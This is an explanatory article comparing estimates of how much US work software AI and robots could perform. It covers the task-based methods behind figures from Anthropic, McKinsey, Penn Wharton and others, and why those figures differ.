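# Robots, AI and Job Displacement: How Much US Work Is Exposed With and Without Physical Automation

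## How exposure to automation is measured

Exposure to automation is the share of work that a technology could do or substantially speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Economists, government agencies and AI companies estimate it to see which jobs a new technology might change and how much of a country's work those jobs make up. Most of the recent US estimates cover software AI, which works only through a computer, such as large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and the agents built on them. A smaller, newer group covers robots, meaning physical machines that autonomously sense and act on their surroundings, including self-driving vehicles.

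A language model can draft a contract but can't unload a truck, so an estimate that covers only software AI will count most manual work as unexposed. The share of US work counted as exposed therefore depends a good deal on whether the estimate includes robots. Exposure figures don't measure how many people would lose their jobs.

### From jobs to tasks

In nearly all of these estimates, researchers treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and judge each task separately. *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, a March 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of teachers. AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom, so a single yes or no for the whole job would be wrong either way.

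The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. According to *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), O*NET groups some 55,000 job titles into about 900 occupations and divides those into about 18,000 short statements of what people do at work. One statement reads "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies."

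O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take. Its surveyors ask workers whether a task is part of their job and, if so, how often they do it, on a seven-point scale whose highest point is "hourly or more." Anyone who wants hours has to estimate or assume them. *GPTs are GPTs*, the 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that is still the standard benchmark for software AI, either gives every task the same weight or counts core tasks double. Anthropic had Claude estimate the time. Bouquet and Sheffi converted the survey answers into yearly counts (260 for a daily task, 2,080 for an hourly one), assumed that all tasks take the same time per occurrence, and divided each task's count by the total for its occupation.

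That assumption can be badly wrong for a particular job. A stock clerk might spend five minutes of every hour scanning labels and 50 minutes once a day counting stock. Over an eight-hour day, scanning takes 40 minutes, less than the count, yet the method gives it eight times the weight. Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much this matters overall by assuming that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original time shares explain 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% if they take five times as long. Errors of this size are probably tolerable in national averages, but they make the score for any single occupation less reliable.

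### Rating what a machine can do

The next step is to decide which tasks a machine can handle. For software AI, the usual test, from Eloundou and colleagues, is whether a worker with access to the system could finish the task in half the time or less at the same quality. A task scores 1 if it would pass with a chatbot alone, 0.5 if it would pass only with extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

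Because there are so many tasks, researchers now use language models for much of the rating. GPT-4 produced the 2023 scores. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, repeated the rating for 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, using seven models that anyone can download. They gave the models news reports and research abstracts, told them to judge each task by the part that takes the most time, and weighted the answers to fit records of how people use Claude. Compared with the old scores, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for general pediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

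The half-point score is a bigger problem than the choice of raters. It represents software that might not exist yet, and no data can settle how much credit that possibility deserves today. Mouchel and colleagues kept every 2023 judgment about what the AI can do, varied only that credit, and counted the US workers whose occupations scored above 0.5. The count rose from 5.5 million with no credit to 74.1 million with full credit.

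Neither set of scores covers robots. Mouchel and colleagues asked their raters to imagine a system with no physical sensors or actuators, so a task that is mostly physical execution scores 0 however good robots become.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) keeps the task-by-task approach but tests whether robots can perform each task today, which often depends on the setting. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that Anthropic's researchers sorted tasks by whether a robot needs a purpose-built setting (such as an assembly line), can work in a structured one (such as an orderly warehouse), or can manage in an open one (such as a road). The headline figure includes all three groups, so a task can count as exposed even if the workplace where people now do it would have to be rebuilt first.

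*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) measures exposure to robots using abilities rather than tasks. It lists 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over terrain, and 52 human abilities that O*NET tracks, such as manual dexterity. A language model scores how closely each capability relates to each ability. An occupation is rated highly exposed if it relies on the abilities most closely related to robot capabilities. The measure includes what robots might do if current research succeeds, and the paper presents it as an upper bound.

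The index from Sartor and colleagues can't, however, produce a percentage of work. When they checked the language model's scores against a survey of people, the order was roughly right but the levels were wrong, and they advise reading the index only as a ranking. This also casts doubt on task-based estimates, because they too use language models as raters and their headline figures are levels.

### Adding the ratings up

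Once each occupation has a share of time on exposed tasks, the total for the economy is a weighted average:

exposed share = sum over occupations of (employment share × share of time on exposed tasks)

Where tasks carry half scores, an hour spent on a task that scores 0.5 counts as half an hour.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 people who all work the same hours, 60 work in offices and 40 in warehouses. Software can do the work that takes up 70% of office workers' time and 10% of warehouse workers' time. Robots can do the work that takes up another 75% of warehouse workers' time, but none of the office work.

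| | Share of workers | Share of pay if office pay is double | Time software can do | Further time robots can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 60% | 75% | 70% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 40% | 25% | 10% | 75% |

Software alone gives (0.60 × 0.70) + (0.40 × 0.10) = 0.46, or 46% of working time. Robots add 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, which takes the total to 76%. This total is combined exposure, the share of work exposed to software AI, robots or both. The robot figure includes only tasks that software does not already cover, so any warehouse hours that both could cover count only once.

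Now suppose that office workers earn twice as much as the other workers, and weight each occupation by its share of total pay. Office workers earn 120 of every 160 units of pay, so their weight rises from 60% to 75%. Software exposure becomes (0.75 × 0.70) + (0.25 × 0.10) = 0.55, or 55%. Robots add 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19 points, for a total of about 74%. Robots can do the same work as before, but their contribution falls from 30 points because that work is lower paid.

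Exposure can be weighted by hours, to measure the share of working time a technology reaches, or by wages, to measure the share of employers' labor bill it reaches. Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks not exposed to language models take up 43% of US labor measured in full-time workers, but only 34% of the wage bill. Nearly two thirds of that unexposed labor is manual, and it pays less than average. Sartor and colleagues find that robot exposure is also higher in lower-paid occupations, so weighting by wages will generally make robots look less important than weighting by hours.

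Some reports instead count the workers whose exposure is above a cut-off, as in the 5.5 and 74.1 million above. In the example, a cut-off of 50% counts 60% of workers as exposed to software, because all the office workers are above it and none of the warehouse workers are. Adding robots raises the warehouse workers' exposure to 85%, so the whole workforce counts as exposed. For the same economy, the three measures therefore give 46%, 55% and 60% without robots, and 76%, 74% and 100% with them. A published percentage means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

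### Exposure, cost, use and displacement

Whether exposed jobs disappear depends on what it costs to automate them and on what employers actually do, but news reports often treat an exposure figure as a count of jobs about to be lost.

Technical exposure covers only what a machine could do. As Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) point out in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, exposure includes both AI that supplements a worker's tasks and AI that performs them. Under the halving test, an economy in which 46% of time goes to fully exposed tasks could save at least 23 hours in every hundred, but not necessarily 46. The robot test counts tasks that a robot could perform outright, so adding the hours exposed to software and robots mixes hours that a machine could shorten with hours that it could take over.

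The formula doesn't include price, so robots would still add 30 points in the example even if a robot cost five times as much as a warehouse worker. Cost-effective automation is the part of exposed work where the machine is also worth buying. Robots are cost-competitive for a task when they can do it at the same output for no more than a worker costs. Anthropic estimates that robots can do tasks making up 34% of US working hours but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Software has a similar, though perhaps smaller, gap. Sartor and colleagues cite 2024 research by Svanberg and others, which found that only a minority of exposed computer vision tasks would be cheaper to automate at the prices of the time.

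Exposure can also be measured by actual use, though no one has complete records of it. In its March study, Anthropic compared the tasks language models could in theory speed up with the tasks people were using Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while observed use covered 33%. The pharmacy task quoted earlier has the top exposure score, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the output can all hold back use. Anthropic's logs also exclude work done with other companies' products, so 33% is best read as a minimum.

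Displacement means workers losing their current jobs because a technology does the work instead. Using a technology doesn't always displace workers. A warehouse that buys robots might lay people off, or it might ship more parcels with the same staff. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed by its usage measure, but it did find signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people into those occupations.

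Headlines blur these distinctions. Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* covers Anthropic's usage measure, which tracks the tasks people bring to Claude and does not count jobs replaced. Anthropic contributed to the confusion by introducing the measure as one of "displacement risk." Similarly, *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) covers research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on how far workplaces have adopted AI, but a reader could conclude from the title that the research measured the spread of robots.

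### Why robotics is the uncertain term

Including robots could change the estimate of total exposure a great deal, but there is less research on them than on software. Measures built for language models largely exclude physical tasks "by construction," as Sartor and colleagues put it, and older robot measures rely on patents or counts of installed machines, which reflect the factory robots of past decades. 최 reports Anthropic's estimate that physical work takes up 46% of US working hours, so leaving robots out treats nearly half of all working hours as unexposed. There is also no agreement on when physical work will become exposed. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collect decades of failed forecasts, including a Wall Street analyst's 1983 remark that the real market for personal robots was ten years off and a South Korean minister's 2005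 prediction that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. They nonetheless think that the robots are now coming, and point to AI models that can guide a robot through unfamiliar settings. Anthropic, extrapolating from past declines in robot prices, estimates that it will take 40 years for robots to become cost-competitive for even 10% of job tasks.

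## How much US work software AI can do without robots

Recent estimates of the share of US work that software AI could do without robots run from about 12% to 44%, and an influential 2023 estimate went as high as 56%. The highest figure is also the oldest, so AI's great improvement since then can't explain the spread. The 12% is a share of wages, the 44% a share of hours and the 56% a share of tasks, and the researchers used different standards for what counts as work a machine can do.

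### The 2023 ratings

Several later estimates reuse the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, assessed whether AI could halve the time needed for each of 19,265 O*NET task descriptions at equal quality. They sorted the tasks into three classes: no exposure, direct exposure (a chatbot alone is enough) and exposure with added software. They counted quality as equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped.

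People and GPT-4 sorted the tasks separately, and both put about 15% in the direct class. Counting the added-software class in full raises the total to 47% by the human ratings and 56% by GPT-4's, while counting it at half weight gives 31% and 35%. The estimate therefore ranges from about one task in seven to about half of all tasks, depending on how much weight one gives to software that nobody had written yet.

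The ratings are rougher than their later use suggests. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models, and few of them had firsthand knowledge of the jobs they rated. They also judged many tasks through general activities that several occupations share. Cashing checks in a casino and e-mailing confirmations for an online shop both count as carrying out financial transactions, though only the casino worker has to be there in person. GPT-4 and the human raters chose the same class about 66% of the time. GPT-4's own ratings matched only 76% of the time across two versions of the instructions. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they expected real time savings to be smaller than their estimates.

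### Four recent estimates

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) gives the simplest estimate, that AI could automate tasks accounting for 25% of all US work hours. The article doesn't explain how the bank's economists decide which tasks can be automated, so the figure is hard to compare with others. It measures potential automation, and the bank's forecast of displaced workers is much lower.

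*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, gives a higher estimate. It estimates that "agents" could perform tasks that take up 44% of US work hours, and that robots bring the total to 57%. The report uses "agent" for any technology that automates nonphysical work, whether or not it involves AI. For each task, it compares the level of human skill required with what existing technology can do, including technology that has worked only in a lab.

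Nonphysical work makes up 65% of US hours in this analysis, so agents could take on about two thirds of that work. Much of the rest depends on social and emotional skills, such as a teacher's ability to tell from a student's face that the student doesn't understand the lesson. McKinsey's published figures use the later, more cautious of two scenarios based on expert estimates. Under the earlier scenario, the share of all work hours that agents and robots together could take on would rise from 57% to 65%.

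The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, examined how exposure varies from job to job in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025). It used a separate scale that Eloundou and colleagues also applied to O*NET tasks. The scale rates how much of a task AI could complete at high quality, with five levels: none, up to half, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, and all of it.

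By this measure, AI could do none of the work in 29% of jobs and less than half of it in another 29%. It could do 90 to 99% of the work with minimal oversight in more than a quarter of jobs, and all of it in only about 1%. In the remaining jobs, roughly 15%, it could do at least half of the work but less than 90%. Penn Wharton calls a job exposed if AI could do at least half of its work, which makes 42% of jobs exposed. Weighting each job's pay by the share of its work that AI could do puts exposure at 40% of labor income.

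AI could take over an average of around 40% of a job, but few jobs in this distribution are near that average. In more than half of jobs, AI could take over either nothing or nearly everything.

The lowest of the recent figures, 11.7%, comes from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The paper catalogs more than 13,000 AI tools and matches them to the skills that 923 occupations require. It counts a skill as automatable if a language model can use a tool to perform it. The estimate excludes robots and weights skills by importance and occupations by wages and employment.

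The 11.7% is therefore a share of the value of wages, and the team estimates that share at about $1.2 trillion. (11.7% of the $9.4 trillion total wage bill it cites would be about $1.1 trillion.) Fortune (2025) instead reported it in a headline as nearly 12% of the workforce that AI "can already replace," although the article said that capability doesn't automatically lead to widespread job losses. Chopra and colleagues consider the result conservative because they count only tools that companies already use. But they also assume that a skill AI can perform in one occupation carries over to others, which raises the figure.

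| Estimate | Published | What counts as exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 2023 | AI could halve the time at equal quality | 15% of tasks with a chatbot alone, 47–56% with added software |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | AI could do at least half of the work | 42% of jobs, 40% of labor income |
| Chopra and colleagues | October 2025 | A usable AI tool exists for the skill | 11.7% of wage value |
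| Yee and colleagues | November 2025 | Technology, including lab demonstrations, has the skill required | 44% of hours |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2026 | AI could automate the task | 25% of hours |

### Why the figures differ

AI can speed up more tasks than it can automate. Anthropic's theoretical figures, based on the 2023 time-saving ratings, are 94% for computer and mathematical occupations and 90% for office and administrative ones. Penn Wharton's figures for the same two groups, based on the automation scale, are 63% and 76%. Some of the gap must come from weighting, since Anthropic weights tasks by the time they take, but one would still expect the automation figures to be lower. A programmer, for example, might write a module in half the time with AI and still have to decide what the module should do.

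The estimate also depends on the time-saving threshold. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 which O*NET tasks a language model could shorten by at least 10%, rather than 50%. GPT-4 rated 63% of the tasks as meeting this lower threshold, more than the highest total from 2023.

Researchers can also interpret the same ratings differently. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the automation scale to estimate that AI could affect about 20% of GDP, half of Penn Wharton's 40%. Penn Wharton attributes the gap to the scores that Eloundou and colleagues had assigned to the five levels for convenience (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean that AI could do 50% of a task, and he excluded that level because he wanted only tasks where AI could do more than half. But the original definition of that level covers tasks that are 50 to 90%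 automatable. Penn Wharton included those tasks with a weight of 0.7 and gave the next level 0.95, where Acemoglu had used 0.75.

Penn Wharton's reading is closer to the original definitions, but it also involves choices, because it treats a task that AI could do 40% of as entirely unexposed. Giving such tasks a weight of 0.25 raises the estimate from 40% to 48%. The estimate more than doubles between Acemoglu's version and this one, although both use the same judgments about what AI can do.

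Credit for software that doesn't exist yet has an even larger effect, as the range from 5.5 to 74.1 million exposed workers in the 2023 ratings showed. Mouchel and colleagues ran the same test on the 2026 ratings from their seven models:

| Credit for exposure that needs added software or vision | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
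| A quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The newer ratings more than double the count with no credit but cut it by a third with full credit. Whether this table shows exposure rising or falling since 2023 therefore depends on the amount of credit.

The newer count varies less because the 2026 models placed only 12 to 24% of tasks in the classes that depend on added software or image systems, whereas GPT-4 had placed 41% there. Six of the seven put more tasks in the direct class than GPT-4 had. They also put many more in the unexposed class, partly because Mouchel and colleagues told them to judge each task by its slowest part. Without that instruction and the news reports and workplace details that came with it, the same seven models would have produced a half-credit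 count of 69.0 million workers instead of 39.0 million.

The AI that raters have in mind has changed as well. During the 2023 rating, publicly available chatbots came from the GPT-3.5 family. Mouchel and colleagues described a current agent that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. Some of what counted as added software in 2023 is now part of the product. However, the seven raters are fairly small models, and Mouchel and colleagues suspect that this makes them too conservative about what the largest systems can do. Anthropic's 94% and Penn Wharton's 40% both rely on ratings from the GPT-4 period, so we can learn little from them about what three more years of progress have added.

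Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks exposed through software built on language models make up 42% of US employment but 52% of the wage bill. The wage share is higher because this work pays better than average. Tasks a chatbot could speed up without extra software make up about 15% of both employment and wages.

The Iceberg Index figure is 11.7% of wages, while McKinsey's is 44% of hours. Most of the exposed work in the Iceberg Index is administrative, financial or professional. If that work pays more than average, it accounts for less than 11.7% of hours, so measuring both in hours would widen the gap. The difference probably comes from what each team counts. The Iceberg Index counts tools that companies already use, while McKinsey counts anything shown to work, even in a lab.

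McKinsey's 44% of hours is close to Bouquet and Sheffi's 42% of employment, but the match is mostly luck. McKinsey counts work that technology could take over, while Bouquet and Sheffi count work that a person could finish in half the time with software that may not exist. Hours are the most useful unit for comparison with robots, and Goldman's 25% and McKinsey's 44% are the two automation estimates in hours. Goldman has not published the rule behind its figure, so it is hard to say which of the two deserves more weight.

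### What people use AI for

These are all estimates of what AI could do. Based on earlier research on computer vision, Penn Wharton assumes that only 23% of exposed tasks will be worth automating with today's tools, which reduces its figure from 40% of GDP to just under 10%.

Anthropic's 33% figure for actual use in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with the theoretical 94%, comes from a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts if it was rated at least partly feasible in 2023 and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Anthropic gives full weight to tasks that people hand over completely and half weight to tasks where Claude assists, then averages the results by working time. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards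 and motorcycle mechanics.

This measure can overstate use as well as understate it. According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task needs at least 100 observations, or about 0.0025% of the traffic, to count as covered. It then counts as covered for every worker who does it, even if most of them have never used a chatbot. The 33% therefore means that people somewhere are bringing these tasks to Claude, not that AI does a third of the work in computing.

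The minimum also obscures how little use there was outside a few fields. Mouchel and colleagues matched Anthropic's data to O*NET and found that only 7.6% of tasks had any recorded coverage. The feasibility requirement also excludes any task that GPT-4 wrongly rated infeasible in 2023, however often people now use Claude for it. This probably matters little so far, since such tasks account for 3% of Claude use.

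Other data suggest that few occupations use AI for most of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) applies a similar method to WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It finds that only 0.4% of occupations use AI for at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with the 4% Anthropic researchers reported in 2025. WildChat also shows less use in education than Anthropic's data and more in protective services such as policing. Some of these differences probably arise because the products attract different users, not because the work differs.

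More fundamentally, chat logs leave out people who did the same task without AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveys workers instead. In four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, respondents saw the ten most important O*NET activities for their occupation and reported which they regularly do and which of those they had used AI to help with. Their answers give the share of people doing each task who use AI for it, whichever company's product they choose. This share can't be converted into hours, because a worker who reports using AI for a task might have used it once or all day.

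### Whether the output is good enough

Mertens and colleagues had AI attempt work tasks and asked people with at least six months' experience in the occupation to grade the results, whereas exposure ratings are opinions about what AI could do. They started from the 63% of O*NET tasks that passed their 10% test and had GPT-5 write realistic examples of each. Every example had to include all the necessary information and be answerable in text. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered about 12,000 examples. The graders, who didn't know that the answers came from AI, scored each one from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it, with 7 or more meaning the work was usable without edits.

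In the July 2026 version of the study, 60% of the answers reached 7 or higher. About half (49.7%) were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the chance of acceptance is only about 7 percentage points lower for a task that takes ten times as long.

The averages include some fairly old models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and newer models have come out since. If the trend holds, success rates will reach between 88% and 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because they doubt that computing power can keep growing as it has.

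A success rate of seven in ten is impressive, but it is too low for an employer who wants to remove the human check. At a required success rate of 80%, the best models in the study could be relied on only for tasks of about five minutes or less. The test was in some ways easier than real work, because someone had already gathered everything the model needed. Mertens and colleagues left out work that involves opening and editing files, navigating a company's software, or going back and forth with a client. The test was also harder in some ways, because models had to answer in 700 words or fewer and couldn't use the tools that today's agents have.

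Legal work had the lowest acceptance rate, 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69.0%. Construction, at 68.4%, had a higher rate than computer and mathematical work, at 55.6%. Physical jobs rank this high because the study covers only the parts of each job that a model can do in text. A construction supervisor's written report might well be easier to produce than a legal brief, but writing reports is a small part of construction work.

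If every task that passed the 10% test had the same 60% acceptance rate, models could produce usable output for 0.63 × 0.60, or about 38%, of all O*NET tasks. This rough estimate is generous because many of those tasks are only partly text. For example, a model may be able to write up a roof inspection, but a person still has to climb onto the roof. According to MIT Sloan, Mertens expects people and AI to divide up the work within jobs, since many jobs include tasks that language models can't do.

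### Why manual work scores near zero

The least exposed occupations in all of these measures are mostly manual. Penn Wharton estimates that 2.6% of tasks are exposed in building and grounds cleaning, 8.9% in construction and extraction, 13.1% in installation and repair, 14.4% in production, and 20.0% in transportation and material moving. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports similar averages on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.069 for construction and extraction and 0.217 for transportation and material moving, compared with 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

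Physical tasks are scored at zero by design, so the little exposure that remains in these jobs comes mostly from paperwork, scheduling and messages. Better ratings of software lower the scores further. Mouchel and colleagues find that the share of physical tasks scoring 0.10 or less rose from 79% in the 2023 ratings to 84% in the 2026 ratings, while average exposure among the lowest-paid fifth of workers fell from 0.18 to 0.13. They caution against taking a low score as a sign that a job is safe, partly because the news and research they gave their raters covers offices much better than physical workplaces.

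Yee and colleagues estimate that work requiring physical capabilities takes up 35% of US work hours, so by their definitions, software alone could do at most 65%, however capable it became. If physical work takes up 46% of hours, as Anthropic estimates, the maximum is 54%.

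## How far the share rises when robots are counted

Two recent studies estimate how much US work is exposed to software and robots together, and they disagree about how much robots add. Anthropic finds that about 80% of working hours are exposed to language models, robots or both, and that robots can do 34 points of that. Yee and colleagues at McKinsey put the total at 57%, with 13 points from robots. The two software estimates are almost the same, so robots account for nearly all of the 23-point gap between the totals. Most of that gap seems to depend on whether to count work that a robot could do only if someone first rebuilt the workplace around it.

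### Anthropic's robot exposure index

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff built Anthropic's index, which covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. They had Claude judge whether today's robots can perform each physical task and, if so, in which of the three kinds of setting. According to Sartor and colleagues, a task counts if robots have demonstrated it, even if nobody uses them for it commercially. The results are shares of working hours.

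Physical work takes up 46% of those hours. Robots can do 74% of it, which is 34% of all hours. The settings contribute very unequal amounts:

| Where robots can do the work | Share of all hours | Share of physical work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in purpose-built settings | about 23% | 50% | Putting parts together on an assembly line |
| In structured settings | about 10% | 22% | Carrying goods through an orderly warehouse |
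| In open settings | about 1% | 2% | Driving on a public road |
| Nowhere yet | about 12% | 26% | Much of the hands-on work in nursing and general repair |

Half of all physical work is therefore work that robots can do only in places designed for them. A robot arm can easily bolt a door to a car if a conveyor brings every car to the same spot, facing the same way. The same arm would be of little use in a repair garage, where every car comes in with a different fault. A warehouse is harder for a robot than an assembly line because people walk through it and boxes aren't always where they should be, but the floor is flat and the aisles are usually clear. On a street, a robot has to handle unpredictable conditions. Robots can so far do only about one hour of work in a hundred under such conditions.

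Economy-wide averages hide large differences between jobs. Robots can do 97% of the work in packing, according to 최, and driving jobs also rank high. In nursing and general repair, Anthropic finds that robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled environments. Making these workplaces more orderly wouldn't help much, because the robots lack the skills.

### Adding robots to software

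Subtracting the robots' 34 points from the combined 80% leaves about 46% of hours that are exposed to software AI but not to robots. (It is a coincidence that physical work also takes up 46% of hours.)

The software total could be higher than 46%, because a language model might also speed up some of the work that robots can do. Suppose a stock clerk has to count boxes and write up the count. A robot might do the whole task, and a language model might do enough of the writing to halve the time. The combined figure counts those hours once, and the subtraction assigns them to robots. If there are many such hours, robots add fewer than 34 points to an estimate that already covers software. Anthropic's summary that "robots do work where LLMs cannot" suggests the overlap is small, but the 34 points are still best read as the most that robots could add.

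Counting robots raises the exposed share by up to three quarters on these figures, from 46% to 80%, and by about 30% on McKinsey's, from 44% to 57%. McKinsey's figures for robots and software don't overlap, because McKinsey classes every hour as either physical work, which only robots can take over, or nonphysical work, which only software can.

Anthropic's 80% may also combine ratings of current robots with ratings of software that is more than three years old. The robot ratings are from 2026, but the software ratings may be the 2023 ones that Anthropic used in its March study.

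### McKinsey's estimate

Yee and colleagues break about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities and base the level of skill a machine has to match on how people do each one now. Physical activities are those that require motion, such as moving objects, operating machinery, assembling parts and other work that depends on strength or dexterity.

Physical work takes up 35% of US work hours by this definition. Robots could do 13 percentage points of that, or 37% of physical work hours, which is half of Anthropic's 74%. McKinsey thinks the other 22 points stay with people because most physical work still requires fine motor skills, dexterity and awareness of the surroundings that machines can't yet reproduce reliably.

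Anthropic's figure would still be much higher than McKinsey's under McKinsey's less cautious scenario, which has a total of 65%. Even if all eight of the added percentage points were robot work, robots could do only 21% of hours, or 60% of physical work.

McKinsey's pay data allow a rough estimate of the share of wages that goes to the 13% of hours robots could do. Average pay is about $42,000 a year in the occupations that robots could mostly take over, such as stockers, welders and cooks, and about $68,000 across all the occupation groups, weighted by size. If every hour that robots could do were paid at the lower rate, those hours would account for about 8% of wages.

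### Why one figure is 34 and the other 13

Each robot figure is the share of work that is physical, multiplied by the share of physical work that robots can do.

| | Anthropic | Yee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work, share of hours | 46% | 35% |
| Share of physical work robots can do | 74% | 37% |
| Exposed to robots, share of hours | 34% | 13% |
| Exposed to software only | 46% | 44% |
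| Combined exposure | 80% | 57% |
| Unexposed | 20% | 43% |

Anthropic's estimate counts more work as physical than McKinsey's does and assumes robots can do a larger share of it, but the second difference matters more. If McKinsey had used Anthropic's broader definition of physical work and kept its own view of robots, its robot figure would be 0.46 × 0.37, or about 17%. If it had kept its definition and adopted Anthropic's view of robots, the figure would be 0.35 × 0.74, or about 26%. Depending on which change is made first, the definition of physical work explains between 4 and 8 points of the 21-point gap, and the view of what robots can do explains the remaining 13 to 17.

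The estimates of how much work is physical probably differ because some tasks are mixed and because researchers have to estimate how long tasks take. If a technician walks up to a boiler, reads a gauge and enters the number, a researcher could reasonably classify the task as physical or non-physical. O*NET doesn't record hours, so a modest change in the time assumed for each task can shift the total. Bouquet and Sheffi's results imply a still lower figure, a little under 29% of US labor, but they count only the manual work that language models can't speed up.

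Prototypes, robot definitions and timing don't explain the gap. Both studies accept demonstrations, so Anthropic isn't being more generous about prototypes. McKinsey defines robots more broadly, as any machine that does physical work, with or without AI, while Anthropic includes only machines that sense and act autonomously. That difference should make McKinsey's figure higher. McKinsey's estimate is for 2024, but Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do only about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before, which would add less than a percentage point to the share over two years.

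The remaining difference is the standard that the robot has to meet. McKinsey works out the necessary capabilities from the way people do an activity now, so a robot has to match some of the worker's abilities. Anthropic's purpose-built category lets the workplace make up for abilities that the robot lacks. For example, a person who caps bottles by hand needs nimble fingers, but a capping machine on a bottling line doesn't, because the line holds every bottle upright in the same position. The machine would fail a test of finger dexterity but pass a test of whether the bottles end up capped.

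Without the purpose-built category, Anthropic's figure falls from 34% of hours to about 11%, close to McKinsey's 13%. The 11% comes only from subtracting published totals, and the two studies almost certainly don't count the same tasks. McKinsey thinks robots could in theory do nearly all the work of a group of occupations that includes welders and machine operators. This group makes up 8% of the workforce, so it could account for more than half of the 13 points. Many of these people work in factories, where a robot often depends on a purpose-built line, so some of McKinsey's 13 points probably belong in the category subtracted from Anthropic's figure.

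The subtraction is still useful because it separates what robots could do in workplaces much as they are from what they could do once employers had rebuilt whatever can be rebuilt. The first is around a tenth of US work hours in both studies, and Anthropic's 34% is the better guide to the second. The second is worth considering because manufacturers have long rearranged factories around machines. But the 23 percentage points that depend on purpose-built workplaces aren't all equally likely to be realized. A restaurant chain could move its vegetable chopping to a central plant full of machines, but a roof has to be repaired where it is.

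### A global estimate that includes cost

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, count software and robots together in a different way. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rate 18,797 O*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries. A task counts as exposed if current technology could take over or reorganize a meaningful part of its core at sufficient quality, reliability and "effective cost." It doesn't count if the technology would help a worker without much reducing the labor needed. Anthropic and McKinsey, by contrast, leave cost out of their exposure figures.

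The model also assigns each exposed task to one of five kinds of technology. One is physical execution by robots and other machinery. The other four cover software that follows fixed rules, plans and controls, transforms information, or makes predictions. The assignment depends on the mechanism that produces the result, so a robot that uses AI vision to pick items in a warehouse belongs under physical execution, while a program that plans a driver's route belongs under planning. Each task has only one main technology, so no task is counted twice.

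The exposed share ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, the highest of any country. The US figure therefore can't exceed 61.6%, even with every kind of automation included. That is well below Anthropic's 80%, although the comparison is loose because the 80% is a share of hours rather than tasks. The paper's main results show the mix of technologies by countries' income level and don't isolate robots in the United States, so they can't be used to choose between 34% and 13%.

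These results show how much the surroundings matter. Garg and colleagues used the same task list and model throughout and changed only the country where the work was assumed to take place. The highest result was nearly 19 times the lowest. Anthropic's settings have a similar effect within one country, where the robot figure is 1%, 11% or 34% depending on how orderly the surroundings are assumed to be.

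### How far to trust the ratings

Sartor and colleagues found that their language model's scores were in a sound order but at the wrong levels. The same weakness appears in work they cite by Lyu and Thompson (2026). This is a serious problem for a figure such as 74%, which depends entirely on the levels being right.

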